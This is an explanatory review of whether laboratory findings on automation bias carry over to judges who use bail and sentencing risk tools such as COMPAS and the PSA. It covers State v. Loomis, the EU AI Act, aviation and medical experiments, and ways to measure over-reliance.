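# Automation bias in judges who use risk assessment tools: whether the laboratory findings carry over

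## Risk tools in court and the worry about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, which leads to errors when the aid is wrong. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying people who worked with cockpit automation, and researchers later looked for it in medicine and other fields where a computer advises and a person decides. It became a concern in courts when judges, above all in the United States, began to receive statistical estimates of the chance that a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. Many lawyers, legislators and judges expect automation bias to lead judges to follow bad estimates or stop looking for information the estimates leave out. Most of the evidence behind that expectation comes from people who were not judges and were doing other kinds of work.

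### The terms

Suppose a judge is about to sentence a woman for theft, and the file contains a long report on her life and a one-line risk score. The judge would ordinarily read the report. If the judge relies on the score instead, that is automation bias, even if the score is right and no harm follows.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. For example, a bail judge might receive scoresheets that a computer has filled in from court records. For the first few weeks the judge compares each sheet with the record, finds no mistakes, and stops checking. Months later the computer counts an old conviction twice, and the judge does not notice.

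Researchers sort the mistakes that automation bias causes into two types. A commission error is following an aid's advice when the advice is wrong. For example, a scoresheet might list a missed court date that belongs to another man of the same name, and the judge might jail the defendant because of the inflated score. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a defendant might have a low score and no warning on his sheet, while the police report describes threats against a witness, which the instrument does not record. The judge releases him without checking the report.

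Both examples involve an error in the record or a gap in the form, because such faults are easy to see. Errors in a forecast are harder to identify. If a defendant with an estimated 20% risk reoffends, that alone does not show the estimate was wrong.

### What a risk instrument takes in and puts out

A risk instrument is a scored checklist or statistical model that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or miss court. Most courts use simpler tools than "algorithm", the usual word in public debate, suggests. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

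Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in bail decisions. It uses nine factors about the defendant, including age, pending charges and past convictions. The weights on these factors appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and to have been rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for violence.

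Most of the public argument has been about COMPAS, a commercial product of Equivant (formerly Northpointe). It draws on the defendant's criminal record and an interview, and covers matters such as family, attitudes and social exclusion. The American Judges Association's *Should Judges Be More Cautious About Risk Assessment Instruments?*, a 2018 blog post, reproduces an account by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who say that COMPAS uses 137 features of a person to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. They also say they could match its accuracy with only two features. Equivant has published little about the formula, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a simple sum of weighted items.

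Virginia introduced its nonviolent risk assessment in 2003 for use at sentencing. It applies to people convicted of nonviolent offences and adds up points for their characteristics and record. Those who score below a set cut-off are recommended for diversion from prison to another sanction. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, so the instrument was designed to favour leniency.

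Virginia's cut-off shows why the score and the recommendation need separate names. A risk score is the instrument's estimate, given as a number or a category, without advice on what to do. A recommendation is an action, such as release or diversion, that a policy attaches to the score. Somebody has to set that policy by deciding, for example, whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as "high", and statistics alone cannot settle the question. Lowering the threshold flags more people who would not reoffend but misses fewer who would. A judge who would have chosen a different threshold can therefore believe the score and still reject the recommendation. Some instruments give the judge a recommendation along with the score, while others give only the score, as COMPAS did in the case described below. When judges receive only a score, they have to work out what follows from it, and it is much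 harder to tell afterwards whether they "followed" it.

### How accurate the instruments are

The percentage of correct predictions is misleading when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

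By that measure the instruments are informative but far from reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report two systematic reviews. For six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing instruments, Fazel and colleagues (2022) found a much wider range, from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82. The range narrowed to 0.57–0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Given one defendant who will fail on release and one who will not, a typical pretrial tool ranks the one who will fail as higher risk about two times in three.

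Even these figures warrant some caution. A tool may rank people well and still overstate everybody's risk, and very few validation studies report whether the predicted percentages match what happened. Most studies also count rearrests or new convictions, which depend on where police look, and leave out crimes that nobody reported.

The mistakes also fall unevenly by race. ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Overall accuracy was similar, at 67.0% for white defendants and 63.8% for black defendants. But among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. A judge who accepted every score at face value would reproduce that disparity.

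So these tools often give wrong advice, and a judge who always followed them would make many errors. Judges may still have reason to use them. Whether a judge trusts a tool too much depends on how well the judge would have done without it, which is seldom known.

### Bail and sentencing

When setting bail, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. The decision depends on predicting whether the defendant will come back to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. An instrument that estimates these two risks covers most of what the judge has to decide.

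At sentencing, a judge weighs risk alongside desert (how much punishment the offence merits), deterrence and the prospects of rehabilitation. The judge must decide whether to impose prison or another sentence, how long it should last, how much of it to suspend and on what terms. For example, a sixty-year-old bookkeeper who has emptied a pension fund may have a very low risk of reoffending. A judge who sends her to prison against a recommendation of diversion may fully accept the score but think that the crime deserves prison.

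It is hard to infer from court decisions how much judges rely on risk tools. An override (a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation) can suggest that a judge in a bail case saw the risk differently, but in a sentencing case it may not reflect the judge's view of the risk at all. Agreement is ambiguous too, because a judge who diverts a low-risk shoplifter might have done the same without a score. Partly because decisions are easier to interpret in bail cases, researchers have studied bail more than sentencing, and their results should be applied to sentencing with some care.

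### How the worry entered the law

The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Police in La Crosse had arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that the court's use of a score built from group data had denied him an individualised sentence.

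The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set limits for the future. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to determine how severe or how long a sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that:

- the product is proprietary, so its maker has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
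- the scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot single out high-risk individuals;
- several studies have raised the possibility of bias in how COMPAS classifies minority offenders;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not originally design it for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that a court may *consider* a score but may not *rely* on it. Automation bias, if it occurs, would lead a judge from considering a score to relying on it, and the ruling gives no way to tell which a judge is doing. The trial court maintained that it would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may well be true, but no judge can repeat the hearing without having seen the score, and a judge may not know how much the score affected the sentence.

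The warnings rest on the assumption that a judge who knows a tool's limits will discount it by the right amount. Experimenters have since tested similar warnings on lay people. Critics of the ruling also made assumptions. Some cited Paul Robinette's experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which smoke filled a hallway and 26 of 30 participants followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" away from the marked exit. Those participants were in a hurry, while a judge has a file, two lawyers and a duty to give reasons. The experiment cannot show whether that difference matters.

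European law goes further and names the effect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that humans can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that part of this duty is that the people in charge of oversight remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The Act calls this tendency "automation bias", in brackets. It mentions no other cognitive bias, and its legislative history does not explain why it includes only this one.

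The duty does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of uses that includes the administration of justice.

It is also unclear what would count as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* reports that there is no clear standard for when an overseer has recognised automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act places the duty mainly on the providers of AI systems, although the bias also arises from design and from the setting where people use the systems. In a courthouse, that setting includes the length of the docket and the time available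 for each case, which the software company does not control.

The Norwegian bar association, Advokatforeningen, gave another warning in October 2026, when it responded to draft guidance on AI from the national courts administration. According to Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, the association fears that AI-written drafts will affect judges' own assessment through automation bias. A well-written and apparently balanced draft can set the premises for all later analysis, even when the judge meant to use it only as a tool. The association would keep AI away from weighing evidence, applying the law and writing reasons, but would perhaps allow it to polish a text that the judge has already finished. The risk with a draft is that the judge starts from somebody else's reasoning. A risk score contains no reasoning for the judge to adopt, so evidence about automation bias with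 one will not settle whether it occurs with the other.

Senior English judges have raised similar concerns about their own profession. In a speech covered by Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that if a judge has 1,000 machine decisions to review, economic and time pressures will "inevitably" lead to approval. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* describes a lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp spoke of a slide from standardised risk scores to standardised outcomes.

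Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court argued, in remarks carried by the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, that people accept a machine's answer because it is usually right, so the bias grows as the machine improves. If he is correct, judges might defer less to today's risk instruments, which have modest AUCs, than they would to a better tool. But judges rarely find out that a score was wrong, especially about someone who stayed in jail, so they may think the instrument is better than it is.

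These are predictions by experienced people and deserve some weight, but none of them is a measurement. The American Judges Association post claims more directly that some judges already apply risk instruments so rigidly that the tool replaces their judgment, but it offers no cases or figures. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research to date that judges often override recommendations, that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Most of that evidence comes from a few instruments in American courts, and the average effect could be small even if some judges defer too much and others ignore the tools entirely. Do judges who use risk instruments show automation bias, or do they tend to give the scores too little weight, and how strong is the effect in either direction?

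## What laboratory studies of automation bias found

The expectation that judges will defer to risk scores comes from experiments in which people watched instruments on a screen. The experimenters knew the right response to every event and decided in advance when the automated aid would fail, so they could count participants' errors exactly, which nobody can do for judges' decisions about real defendants.

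### Watching an automated system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first evidence that complacency harms performance. They ran two experiments with forty people on a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

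After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the monitoring, people caught the failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. Participants could therefore spot the failures, but they missed them when the routine behaved predictably and other tasks competed for their attention.

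### The same events with and without an aid

People who miss an event while using an automated aid might have missed it without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) therefore compared people with and without an aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always correct.

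The aid gave no message during six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. During six other events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed the instructions every time.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid did better over the whole session than students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. Skitka and colleagues' summary, that people without the aid outperformed people with it, holds only for those twelve events. The total for students with the aid was almost the same as the aid's reliability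 of 88%. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having, so a court that finds some judges following wrong scores would not yet know whether to withdraw the instrument.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%, but they relied on it anyway. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load" responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Asking people whether they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how closely they check it.

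### Failing to look or failing to believe

A student who obeys a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students knew what both sources recommended and how often each was right, and had to choose which engine to shut down. They generally chose the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer.

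Students also showed no overall preference for the computer in two more versions, one about a car with a possible oil problem (69 students) and one about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (61 students). They tended to side with whichever source recommended action. In the reactor version, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown and towards the gauges when the gauges did. An experimenter could easily mistake this tendency for automation bias if the computer's wrong advice always recommended action.

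Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not check. The evidence for this is indirect. A student with a page of text and exact reliability figures has an easier job than somebody tracking a moving target, and may weigh conflicting information more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a later paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, however, found that people made these errors partly because they overlooked other information and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own. Showing people the contrary evidence should help those who overlooked it, but it will not do much for those who trust the aid more than themselves.

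### The attention account

The most influential explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

1. A person has several tasks and cannot attend fully to all of them. An aid takes over one task and does it well.
2. The person moves attention to the tasks that still need it. This is sensible, and it is usually the reason for having the aid.
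3. Because the aid seldom fails, reduced checking has no visible cost. The person learns that checking is unnecessary and does less of it.
4. When the aid does fail, the person lacks the information that would expose the failure, and makes an omission or a commission error.
5. A failure that the person notices can break the cycle by drawing attention back to the aid, at least for a while.

This account fits the 1993 results well. When a routine's reliability keeps changing, people are regularly reminded that it can fail, and people with only one task have nothing else to attend to. The account also allows that people can look at the right gauge without taking in the reading, so a record of what somebody opened or glanced at does not prove that they checked it.

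Parasuraman and Manzey also claim that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias, they say, affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Training reduced some automation errors but not others. In another of the experiments in Skitka's report, 144 students worked on the flight task, either alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which said that they *could* verify the aid's directives. Others were told that they *must* verify them. A third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directives, the usual group obeyed 3.84 on average, the "must verify" group 3.31 and the trained group 2.59. Only the trained group did significantly better. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made no difference,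 and neither did a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in an aviation psychology journal.

Teaching people about specific errors can help them somewhat when the advice they get is wrong, while a general order to be careful seems to do little. Wisconsin's written warning on COMPAS scores is arguably closer to the general order, since it lists the tool's limits without showing a judge what mistaken reliance on it would look like.

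### Workload, reliability and accountability

If attention is the cause, people with more to do should rely on aids more. Goddard and colleagues examined such influences in a 2012 review that is still widely cited in the medical literature. According to the summary in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), the review found that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on the aid. Experience and confidence in one's own decision reduced it, though experienced users were still susceptible. A general readiness to trust had the strongest influence.

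A second review, by Lyell and Coiera in 2017, found automation bias even among people with only one task, according to Romeo and Conti, whereas the 1993 experiment had found no problem in that condition. The bias seemed to depend on how hard it was to verify the aid's output. The two results are compatible if checking was easy in the flight simulator and hard in some of the later tasks, because a difficult check can use up people's attention even when they have no other work. This matters for courts because a judge usually handles one case at a time but may find a risk score very hard to verify.

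Higher reliability also tends to increase the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more errors with aids whose accuracy stayed high than with aids whose accuracy alternated between high and low. This gives some experimental support to Lord Sales's remark that the bias grows as the machine improves. But most of these aids were far more accurate than today's risk instruments.

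The evidence on accountability is less consistent. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight data on computer screens, in simulated flights with automation failures. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel accountable. The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared but would have fitted their decision, which is a reason for caution about professionals' accounts of how they used an aid.

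*Accountability and Automation Bias* reports a clearer benefit, with less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Kupfer and colleagues found a different result among people who selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. According to Romeo and Conti, telling these participants about possible AI errors significantly increased their checking, while emphasising their responsibility did not. It is therefore too early to assume that having to give reasons and face appeals protects judges from automation bias.

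### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the more basic objection that a missed failure does not show complacency. Checking takes time away from other work, so a sensible operator will check a reliable system only now and then. Even an operator who checks at the best rate will miss some failures between checks. Before calling an operator complacent, a researcher needs to work out the best rate and show that the operator checked less often.

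Suppose each check takes one minute and each unnoticed failure wastes 50 minutes. If the aid fails once in 100 cases, checking all 100 takes 100 minutes and saves 50, so the operator should not check. If it fails five times in 100 cases, the same checks save 250 minutes and are worth making. An operator who never checks misses every failure in both cases, but is complacent only in the second.

The objection seriously weakens the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people missed without establishing how often they should have looked. The experiment with the 80 students holds up somewhat better. The overall scores make reliance on the aid look reasonable, but students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so any attention they saved on the gauges brought no measurable benefit to their tracking. They could also have caught each wrong directive by checking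 the gauges or the map, which they knew were always right.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to answer the objection directly in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers determined which readings were needed to verify it and recorded which ones participants called up. Participants checked too few of the necessary readings, and commission errors were associated with especially little checking. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked more.

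This is an advance because it measures checking itself. It does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, since verifying every diagnosis completely may also be a poor use of time. A full answer would require estimating how much effort an extra check takes and how much benefit it would bring. Researchers can set these values in a simulator, but they usually don't have them for professional work, and most recent studies count only how often people accept wrong advice.

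### Doctors, teachers and cadets

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments, with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and 2025. Eleven came from healthcare, and some of these show very large effects. Bond and colleagues asked 30 physicians to interpret electrocardiograms. Incorrect automated diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from 84.9% to 41.7%, and that of the other physicians from 86.4% to 27.4%. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI ratings of mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the AI rating was correct and 19.8% when it was incorrect. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The mammogram results do not show how well the radiologists would have done without AI ratings.

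Specialists in both studies resisted wrong advice better but still lost roughly half their accuracy. Kücking and colleagues, who studied 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, also found that diagnostic skill and training in wound care offered some protection. Scepticism about AI helped less. Radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI but relied on it anyway, much as the students in the flight task relied on an aid they had underrated.

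Results outside medicine are less uniform. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. They accepted the advice when it matched a stereotype, rather than deferring to it regardless. Selten and colleagues, and Bashkirova and Krpan, also found confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes) and no automation bias. Counting how often people agree with a tool would not distinguish between the two biases. Romeo and Conti reviewed only studies that dealt with automation bias or over-reliance, so their review cannot be used to estimate how common the effect is across all uses of decision aids.

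Most of these experiments test whether people reject wrong advice at once. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from experience that the advice was worthless. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels did not predict how patients responded, because in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

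The physicians generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results. In the second experiment the drug did not work at all, and they failed to notice that either. In the first experiment, a physician who withheld the drug from "less sensitive" patients saw fewer of them recover, which made the label look right. A judge who detains people with high scores gets even less feedback. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, so they had good reason to believe it at the start. The experiment shows how hard it is to unlearn a wrong classification, but it is weaker evidence of whether doctors would ignore a full medical history.

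A wrong suggestion from a colleague might do as much harm as one from a machine, so none of this establishes that the machine causes the error. To address this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They measured how far each expert's corrected mark remained from an objective rating. When the wrong score was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The experts credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility in the harsh case, and this accounted for over half of the effect. If risk scores work the same way, a wrongly high score could do more harm than a wrongly low one, and a study that averaged the two could miss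 the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also compared human and algorithmic advisers. They asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then let them keep or change their answers after receiving advice. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often after advice from an algorithm than after advice from a human analyst. In the easier trials with an algorithm, where people could check the answer against a guide, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9% of the time.

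Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were much more likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the public. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets needed less advice, since they got 77% of the practice identifications right, against 52% for the public.

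In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct readings at a rate of 7%, lower than the mammogram figures might suggest, while the AI significantly improved performance overall. Time pressure made these errors more severe but no more frequent, a milder effect than the attention account would predict.

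### Findings that could be tested in judges

In most of these tasks, some people followed wrong advice even when they could have known better, and professional expertise reduced the problem without removing it. In several studies the aid improved performance overall despite the errors it caused. The size of the effect varies too much to support a forecast for courts. Skitka's students obeyed about 65% of wrong directives, while the rates were below 10% among the pathologists and among the public in the aircraft task. These percentages have different denominators, and the procedures also differed, since the pathologists and the aircraft spotters had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Romeo and Conti describe work by Cabitza and colleagues in which wrong advice had more influence on people who saw it first, although people who answered first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes.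 The effects of accountability, training and time pressure also vary by task.

The laboratory work does suggest several specific predictions about judges:

- Judges who see a wrong risk score will make more errors than judges who decide the same cases without a score.
- Judges who have a score will more often overlook a danger in the file that the instrument does not record.
- Checking will decline after a long run of scores that appear correct, and recover after a judge notices a mistake.
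- Wrong scores will have more influence when the docket is heavy or the score is hard to verify.
- Judges who write down their own estimate before seeing the score will be less likely to adopt a wrong one.
- Teaching judges about particular errors will reduce commission errors more than omission errors.
- A wrong estimate will sometimes move judges further when it comes from an instrument than when a probation officer gives the same figure, especially if it is too high.

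## What would count as automation bias in a judge

Testing these predictions requires a measure of automation bias that works for judges. Skitka could count how often students obeyed a directive that the gauges contradicted, but no gauge shows when a tool is wrong about a defendant. Researchers who study courts have often used easier measures, such as how often judges agree with a tool or whether decisions changed after courts adopted it, but neither is enough to identify automation bias.

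### Influence, over-reliance and error

The statement that risk scores sway judges can mean three different things:

- Judges decide some cases differently because they have a score.
- Judges give the score more weight than its accuracy, compared with their own, justifies.
- Judges follow wrong scores in cases that they would have decided correctly without them.

A judge shows automation bias by giving a risk assessment tool too much weight or by making extra errors because of it. The tool's influence alone is not a fault, since courts adopt these tools to change decisions.

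Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured influence in bail cases using a natural experiment in which judges received a tool's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The effect is large, but the judges may have been right to change their minds, or may have changed their decisions without changing their views of the defendants. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge may expect blame if a released defendant reoffends, and a lenient recommendation may reduce that blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a similar problem, in which a judge treats the recommendation as the default and is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment.

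A judge who thinks a score is wrong but follows it to avoid blame has weighed the evidence, so strictly this is not automation bias, although a count of wrong decisions will include such cases. The difference matters for remedies, because teaching judges about a tool's limits will not help those who already doubt it.

### Counting the errors that advice causes

The most direct measure is the excess commission error rate. This is the rate of wrong decisions when the advice is wrong, minus the rate of the same wrong decisions in the same cases without advice.

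Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, show why it matters to subtract the errors people make without the tool. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for fictitious patients with a computer system that sometimes gave false alerts and sometimes missed real dangers. Students left out a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert and in 7.4% of scenarios without any alerts, an excess of 56.9 points. They prescribed a dangerous drug 77.8% of the time when the system failed to flag it, but also 49.1% of the time when they had no alert system, so the excess was only 28.7 points.

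The same calculation works for a judge. Suppose a tool recommends release or detention in 100 bail cases, and 30 of its recommendations are wrong. The judge decides the cases without the tool, then decides them again with it, with no memory of the first round.

| | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in the 30 cases where the tool is wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Correct decisions in the 70 cases where the tool is right | 49 | 58 |
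| Correct decisions in all 100 cases | 67 | 70 |
| Decisions that differ from the recommendation | 39 | 24 |
| Commission error rate | 40% | 60% |

Alone, the judge is right in 18 of the 30 cases where the tool is wrong and 49 of the 70 where it is right, for a total of 67. With the tool, the judge is right in 12 and 58, for a total of 70, and overrides the tool 24 times, half of them correctly. The commission error rate has risen from 12 in 30 to 18 in 30, an excess of 20 percentage points, but a court that looked only at accuracy and overrides would probably be satisfied.

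Even so, this judge may be using the tool too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only for cases where the person and the tool would decide differently, because when they agree, we can't tell whether the person relied on the tool. They define over-reliance as following the tool more often than a rational person with the same information would.

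In the example, the judge's unaided decision differs from the tool's recommendation in 39 cases. The tool is right in 21 and the judge in 18. If the judge cannot tell when the tool is right, the best policy is to follow it every time. Assuming that the judge never abandons a decision the tool supports, the judge follows the tool in 15 of the 39 cases. Nine of those changes correct a mistake and six introduce one. By this standard the judge relies too little on the tool, even though the tool causes six commission errors.

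Guo and colleagues also distinguish between the loss from following a tool too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the file contained enough information to settle every disagreement. A perfect reader would then follow the tool in exactly the 21 disagreements where it was right, and would decide 88 of the 100 cases correctly. A perfect reader limited to 15 changes would get 82 right. Of the 18 correct decisions that the judge misses, six come from following the tool too rarely and twelve from following it in the wrong cases. Telling this judge to trust the tool less would address neither problem.

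Anyone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 70% of the time will share some of its mistakes, so excess commission errors measure the harm that wrong advice does but don't prove that the judge was careless. Stronger evidence of automation bias is an error that the judge could have caught, such as following a score that contradicts the record in the file.

Most research on decision aids does not measure reliance this carefully. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments published since 2018 that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately. They found 22, and excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Most of the 22 collected decisions in more than one step, typically by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. Researchers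 can then see who changed a right answer to a wrong one but, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, they cannot tell whether people relied on the advice when it matched their first answer. Judges usually see the score in a report before they have decided anything, so courts have no first answer to compare.

### How much weight is too much?

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance on a finer scale:

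weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending, sees a score of 50%, and settles on 35%. The judge has moved 15 of the 30 points between the first estimate and the score, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A judge who ignores the score has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it has a weight of 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the score had been 21% and the judge had settled on 25% after rereading the file, the weight would be 5.

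The right weight depends on how accurate the judge and the tool are. If neither is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best combination is:

right weight = judge's error variance ÷ (judge's error variance + tool's error variance)

The right weight for a judge to give the tool's estimate depends on the error variance of each, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. If the judge and the tool are equally accurate, the right weight is 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the tool's, it is 0.75, and if the tool's is four times the judge's, it is 0.2. A weight of 0.5 would be under-reliance in the second case and over-reliance in the third.

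A judge and a tool are unlikely to make independent errors, since both rely heavily on the criminal record. Correlated errors reduce the weight a judge should give a tool that is less accurate than the judge. If the tool's error variance is four times the judge's, the right weight is 0.2 when their errors are independent and zero when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

In experiments, people usually give advice too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice from sources that seemed poor, 37% towards neutral sources and 48% towards sources that seemed good. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports weights below 0.5 in an experiment with 46 people, even when the adviser was more accurate than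 the participant. But the 32% shift towards advice that seemed poor would be over-reliance if that advice was as poor as it seemed.

An average can also hide what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites Soll and Larrick's warning that a typical mean weight of 0.3 may come from a mixture of strategies. A judge who ignores seven scores in ten and adopts the other three outright has an average weight of 0.3, but adopts the whole error if one of those three is badly wrong.

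### Why these measures are hard to use in court

Applying either measure to real cases requires knowing which scores were wrong, and court records rarely show this. Researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom judges released, which is known as the selective labels problem. If a judge trusts a score that is too low and releases a dangerous man, a new arrest may expose the mistake, but the record will not show that a score was too high if the judge trusted it and detained a man who would have caused no trouble.

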